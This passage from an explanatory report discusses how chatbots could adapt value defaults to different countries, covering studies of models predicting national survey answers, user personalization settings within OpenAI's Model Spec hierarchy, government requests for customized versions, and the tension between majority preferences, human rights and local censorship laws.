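A simpler method is to mention the country in the conversation. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this on four models with 101 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. They covered 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt and Hindi in India. They asked each model the questions in English without mentioning a country, and measured how far its answers were from those of people in each country. The table shows how much of that distance each change to the prompt removed. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

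| Model | Local language only | "I am from" the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

No prompt could completely close the distance between a model's answers and a country's, because people in a country give many different answers and a model gives only one. But GPT-5.4 came much closer when it predicted what other people would say than when a user mentioned their country, so it had information about national opinion that it didn't apply to the user. Users may prefer this, since a Jordanian who asks about the importance of God may not want the average Jordanian opinion.

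The predictions were best on religion and worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. They helped most in places such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and least in Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions were worse than its original answers. The models could distinguish a very religious country from a secular one but were poor at predicting smaller differences.

Models built for one language didn't solve the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Airavata, a Hindi model, predicted Indian answers about as well as Claude but much worse than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from the answers people gave in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while all four general models moved closer.

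#### Guessing national norms

Eriksson and colleagues' test was harder because it concerned ordinary behavior rather than well-known subjects such as religion. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the models' estimates with the real ratings across societies, and the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. It was higher for kissing and flirting than for talking and reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had taken the same survey in Arabic.

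These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a company let a model guess the right default for each country. Let s be the spread of the guesses as a share of the real spread between countries, and r the correlation between the two. If the guesses are right on average across countries, then:

share of between-country misfit left = 1 + s² − 2rs

For GPT-5, s is 0.49 and r is 0.27, so its guesses would leave about 98 percent of the between-country misfit. If the intraclass correlation were 0.4, correct country defaults would remove 40 percent of all misfit, and GPT-5's guesses would remove about 1 percent. Gemini's guesses would do best, removing 9 percent of the between-country misfit. Claude's would do slightly worse than ignoring countries.

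Exaggerating the differences in GPT-5's guesses until they varied as much as the real ratings would increase the between-country misfit by 46 percent if the guesses got no better at identifying the stricter societies. These calculations use averages over 150 scenarios and concern norms of public behavior, not chatbot replies. Newer models may also know more. But for now, a company that wants good country defaults should survey people in each country rather than ask a model to guess.

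### User settings within fixed limits

The third choice is to let people change how a chatbot treats them, except where a change could seriously harm someone. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM project, and three colleagues called this "personalisation within bounds" in a 2023 paper. The best argument for it is that most disagreement is within countries. A Japanese user who wants blunt answers and one who wants gentle answers can both get them, and the company doesn't have to decide which user is typical.

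OpenAI's rules follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody outside OpenAI's own rule-making | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | The business that deploys the model | A shop's chatbot discusses only its products |
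| User | The user, by asking explicitly | Presenting facts objectively |
| Guideline | The user, even without asking directly | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why truthfulness and tone are at different levels. The chatbot can match its tone to the way someone writes, but it should depart from its usual standard of truth only when the user clearly asks it to. The shopkeeper who writes bluntly could get a blunter reply, but a conspiracy theorist shouldn't get false claims just by sounding sympathetic to them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise separates a few hard limits from defaults that businesses and users can adjust.

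Settings help only the people who change them, which is their main weakness. OpenAI, which also invests in personalization, calls defaults "powerful". The people a default suits least have to notice the problem, learn that they can change it and explain what they want, perhaps in a second language. If educated city dwellers are more likely to change their settings, the option could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

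A setting can also be risky to use. An atheist in a devout family who shares a phone with his brother may not want "secular replies" to appear in the account. The safest default for him would be one that doesn't require him to state his beliefs.

Settings may not work equally well for every value either. Zhang and colleagues gave a large Meta model ten examples of replies that a simulated user had preferred, chosen from deliberately different sets. The judge then favored the model's new replies 86 percent of the time when the user wanted self-expression, but only 59 percent for tradition and 53 percent for survival values, which is barely better than no change. A chatbot may therefore be slow to learn a traditional user's preferences from past choices, though a direct request might work better.

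A company could reduce the burden by asking a few questions at the start, such as how blunt the chatbot should be, and skipping sensitive ones about faith or politics. It could also offer several defaults that reflect different value systems, a possibility OpenAI has raised. A devout Swede and a devout Nigerian could then choose the same one, which country defaults wouldn't allow.

### What companies offer and governments request

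OpenAI has published the most explicit rules on localization. The *Model Spec* sets a few red lines that apply everywhere, including bans on helping with persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization may not override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerned matters such as teenagers and false premises, not localization.

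In 2025, OpenAI began offering partnerships to governments, aiming for ten projects in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described the company's willingness to customize ChatGPT as an important factor for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems. A company that refuses all local changes could lose those countries to a competitor that makes them.

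Much of what governments want has little to do with values. OpenAI has piloted a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. In November 2026, it announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. OpenAI reports that governments want systems they can help build, not just translations.

Other requests are political. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version for the United Arab Emirates government. A person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The general version of ChatGPT would remain available there, with restrictions where Emirati law required them.

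OpenAI's promise not to change the balance of facts covers its consumer products, so it may not apply to a version for a government's own use. Emirati officials who used that version could get a different account of their country's politics than ordinary users do. The technical obstacles are small because OpenAI can further train an existing model instead of building a new one.

The evidence from Google and Meta is less direct. Google restricted what Gemini could say about India's prime minister after a complaint from the government, not a survey of Indians. Meta's forums and preference data don't commit the company to any particular default.

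### Majorities, dissidents and the law

Suppose 70 percent of Borians want a chatbot to encourage married couples to stay together, and a Borian woman asks how to file for divorce. A chatbot whose default follows the majority might urge her to reconsider before it explains how to file.

Supporters of majority rule can argue that someone has to choose the default, and that Borians have a better claim to choose it than a company's staff in California. Countries already decide what their schools teach and what their broadcasters may show. A chatbot that millions of people consult about marriage could affect Borian customs more than any broadcaster does.

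But the chatbot's answer to this woman is private, unlike a broadcast, so giving her the instructions she asked for would do little harm to other Borians. Withholding them could harm her badly if she has an urgent reason to leave. A chatbot that assumes she shares the majority's view would also stereotype her, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model that ignores what is common in a country may erase real cultural differences. The chatbot could avoid both errors here by explaining how to file and offering to discuss the marriage.

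Human rights could set a minimum standard that no majority can override. The woman would get accurate information about the law whatever other Borians wanted, and the majority's view could still affect the tone of the reply. But some people sincerely hold values that conflict with human rights. If a survey respondent believed that men should have more right to a job than women, Agarwal and colleagues' method produced training data that defended this belief. The researchers left it to others to decide whether a model should express such views.

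Their trained models hardly moved toward the national scores on gender equality, and the researchers suggest that the models' existing safety training may have limited the change. A company that believes in equal rights would consider this a success, but someone who wants AI to represent each country faithfully would consider it a failure. Measuring how well the model matches the country can't settle which of them is right.

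A human rights floor also leaves many questions open, such as whether to encourage the nurse to take her promotion or how blunt to be with the shopkeeper. A company still needs some way to choose a default for these questions.

Laws can also conflict with the floor. OpenAI puts human rights among its highest principles but makes an exception to its localization rules for legal compliance. In Albergotti's example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law. This is more honest than a silent omission because the user learns that there is something to look for elsewhere, but the people who may need the information most still don't get it.

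The best argument for complying with a government's request to omit gay rights is that a company that refuses may have to leave the country. A gay teenager there would then lose the chatbot's help with homework, health and everything else. The argument against complying is that each concession makes the next request harder to refuse. A company that has agreed to omit gay rights will have trouble explaining why it won't omit a corruption case, especially if the government passes a law against discussing it.

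A law, such as China's censorship rules for chatbots, also isn't evidence of what the public wants. If a company treats such rules as cultural preferences, it gives the government's wishes the moral weight of the public's. It could instead label them as legal restrictions and apply them only where the law requires. Users in countries with strict rules may still avoid the restrictions, since some open models can run without them on a person's own device.
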